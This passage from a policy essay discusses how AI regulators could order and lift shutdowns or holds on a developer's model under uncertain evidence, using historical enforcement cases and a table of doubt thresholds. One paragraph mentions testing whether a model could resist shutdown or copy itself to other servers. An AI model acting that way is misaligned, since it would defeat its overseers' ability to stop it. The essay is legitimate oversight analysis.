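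When Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed weapons, inspectors could dig up pieces of missiles and bombs, but they could not measure what Iraqis had poured into the ground years before. In early 2003 Iraq proposed a technical study of one dump site to show how much anthrax it had destroyed there. In March, Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that even if the study produced a figure, people could still dispute what it meant. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq later that month.

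The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had started making them again. Iraq had therefore been telling the truth on this point for years but had been unable to prove it.

Iraq had brought much of the suspicion on itself. It had denied until 1995 that it ever had a biological weapons programme, and it was responsible for the gap in the evidence. Inspectors were right not to certify that it had disarmed, because they could not account for the weapons. That was a reason to keep inspecting, but it did not prove that the weapons still existed. A developer that erased its model without a witness would also struggle to prove it had done so, and a regulator could wrongly treat the lack of proof as evidence that the model still existed.

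### Matching the response to the doubt

The decision rule gives each response a different threshold, because some responses would harm a compliant developer much less than others would. In the next table, *M* is the harm that a response would prevent if the developer were cheating. The ratios are invented.

| Response | *M* compared with *W* | When the regulator can use it |
|---|---|---|
| More access for inspectors | 99 times | More than 1% doubt |
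| An outside monitor for six months | 24 times | More than 4% doubt |
| A hold on new releases | 9 times | More than 10% doubt |
| Switching off all 20 sites | Equal | More than 50% doubt |
| A daily fine for refusing access | Does not apply | Proof of the refusal |
| A daily fine for using the model | Does not apply | Proof of the use |

If the checks are clean and about 5% doubt remains, the regulator would lift the hold but keep the monitor and the inspectors for a while. This keeps the case open without treating the developer as a cheat.

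A partial restriction can remove much of the danger while the product stays in use. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the cars stayed on the road and received a software update that added restrictions and alerts for inattentive drivers. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release its new model to existing customers but bar the developer's research staff from using it, if the regulator suspected that secret internal use was speeding up research.

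An outside monitor is useful when a developer follows an order's wording but defeats its purpose. Apple did this, according to a US court that had ordered it to let apps link to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and showed users a warning screen, which the court found was meant to deter them. The court held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an order. Until it decides, a regulator would be safer fining a developer only for acts that the order expressly forbids. A monitor can report other evasions early enough for the regulator to amend the order.

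#### Physical shutdown

Switching off the computers can be justified when no other check can reduce the doubt enough. Koopmanschap and Barten consider closing a whole facility a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. When a missed violation could be catastrophic, *M* may be so large that a few percent of doubt justifies a shutdown.

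An abrupt shutdown can create new dangers, as it did at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013. Firefighters putting out a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The train later rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. A regulator should therefore get a written shutdown procedure from the developer in advance, and it should cover what happens to customers' unfinished tasks.

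Older safety laws differ in how freely officials can order a shutdown, as Perez recounts. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to do so. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first is impractical. The EU's rules on major chemical hazards go further and require national authorities to prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

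Under California's proposal, state officials would step in only if the developer failed or refused to act first, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent bodies would regularly test the shutdown procedures, including whether a model could resist them or copy itself to other servers. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

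### Restarting on evidence

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can end a ban without setting an end date in advance. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned the aircraft on 13 March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. China had banned it two days earlier, and the European regulator one day earlier.

The main fault lay in the design of an automatic flight-control system and how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots. Boeing had to change the software and pilots needed new training, because replacing a broken part would not have solved the problem. The FAA lifted the ban after 20 months, in November 2020, when it issued a list of corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. It had done the same in 2013 with the Boeing 787, after two battery failures. In both cases, airlines could resume flights once they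 had made the required changes, whether or not accident investigators had finished.

An airline cannot secretly fly a passenger jet, so the FAA could concentrate on whether the aircraft was safe. The regulator in the running example has to determine both whether the developer has stopped using the model and whether the danger is gone, and evidence of one does not establish the other. Inspections can show that the developer has probably stopped, which is enough to lift the hold on new releases. Before the regulator lifts the ban on the model itself, the developer also has to show that it has removed the danger, as Anthropic did with a new classifier before it restored Fable 5.

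The regulator should write down both sets of conditions when it issues the order, for example that nine clean site visits will end the hold. This gives the developer a reason to make those visits easy.

### What a court can review

A court needs to check the reasoning of a regulator that acts on incomplete evidence, but a developer may gain little even if it wins, as the 2010 US ban on deepwater drilling shows. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services challenged the ban, and a federal judge blocked it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". He criticised the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

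The department withdrew the ban and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge treated this as contempt and awarded Hornbeck more than $500,000 in legal fees. In 2013 an appeals court reversed his ruling because his order had blocked only the first ban and didn't prohibit the department from imposing another. Meanwhile, rigs had left the Gulf. Perez cites an estimate that the region lost about 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

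The estimate probably includes some losses that the blowout would have caused without any ban. It is still a reason to count lasting damage in *W*, since a developer's customers and engineers may not return when a hold ends. The case also favours basing each hold on reasons specific to that developer. A regulator that put every large developer under a hold because one had cheated would invite the same criticism from a judge.

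In a shutdown case, a court could ask how the regulator estimated its uncertainty, which threshold it applied and whether a milder response would have worked. Judges may defer heavily to the regulator's estimate, as they did when they accepted the government's view that it could not monitor TikTok. They are better placed to judge whether the regulator followed its own published threshold. A statute could stop a regulator from reissuing a measure that a court has blocked by requiring new evidence for any replacement.

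The timing of court review matters as much as the standard of review. California's proposed shutdown orders would take effect immediately and stay in force during a court challenge unless a judge granted a temporary injunction. That is reasonable when a catastrophe is imminent. A hold on new releases is less urgent, so a judge could review it within days of the deadline, before most of the cost to a compliant developer builds up.

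### Fairness to developers that complied

A 10% threshold restrains far more innocent developers than guilty ones. If each developer under a hold has a 15% chance of having disobeyed the order, about 85 of every 100 have obeyed it. Holding them is hard to defend if the hold is long, and much easier to defend if inspectors can end it within weeks. The government could also compensate developers it later clears. This would not reduce the total cost, but it would shift it to the public that the precaution protects and give the agency a financial reason to inspect quickly.

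Developers can also object that the regulator's starting belief, the 80% figure, describes developers in general. A company with a spotless record may resent being judged by what other companies do. The regulator cannot avoid some starting belief, but it can use that belief only for inspections and short-term precautions, and it should base any fine on evidence about that developer alone.

For the most dangerous models, even an honest developer may never reach the threshold. In the running example, a 1% threshold would require a detection probability of about 94%, which inspectors might not achieve at any reasonable cost. The regulator may still be right to keep a restriction in place, but it should then state publicly that the restriction reflects the model's danger and the limits of inspection, not a finding that the developer cheated. It should also review the restriction whenever a better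 method of checking becomes available.

Regulators should publish their threshold and the figures behind a decision, even though many of the figures are guesses and a developer might fairly object to being judged by them. Officials who refuse to name a threshold still apply one, and nobody can check whether they apply it equally to a favoured company and an unpopular one. If the figures are published, the developer can challenge each assumption and see whether a plausible change would reverse the decision. If it would, the regulator should visit more sites before relying on the result.
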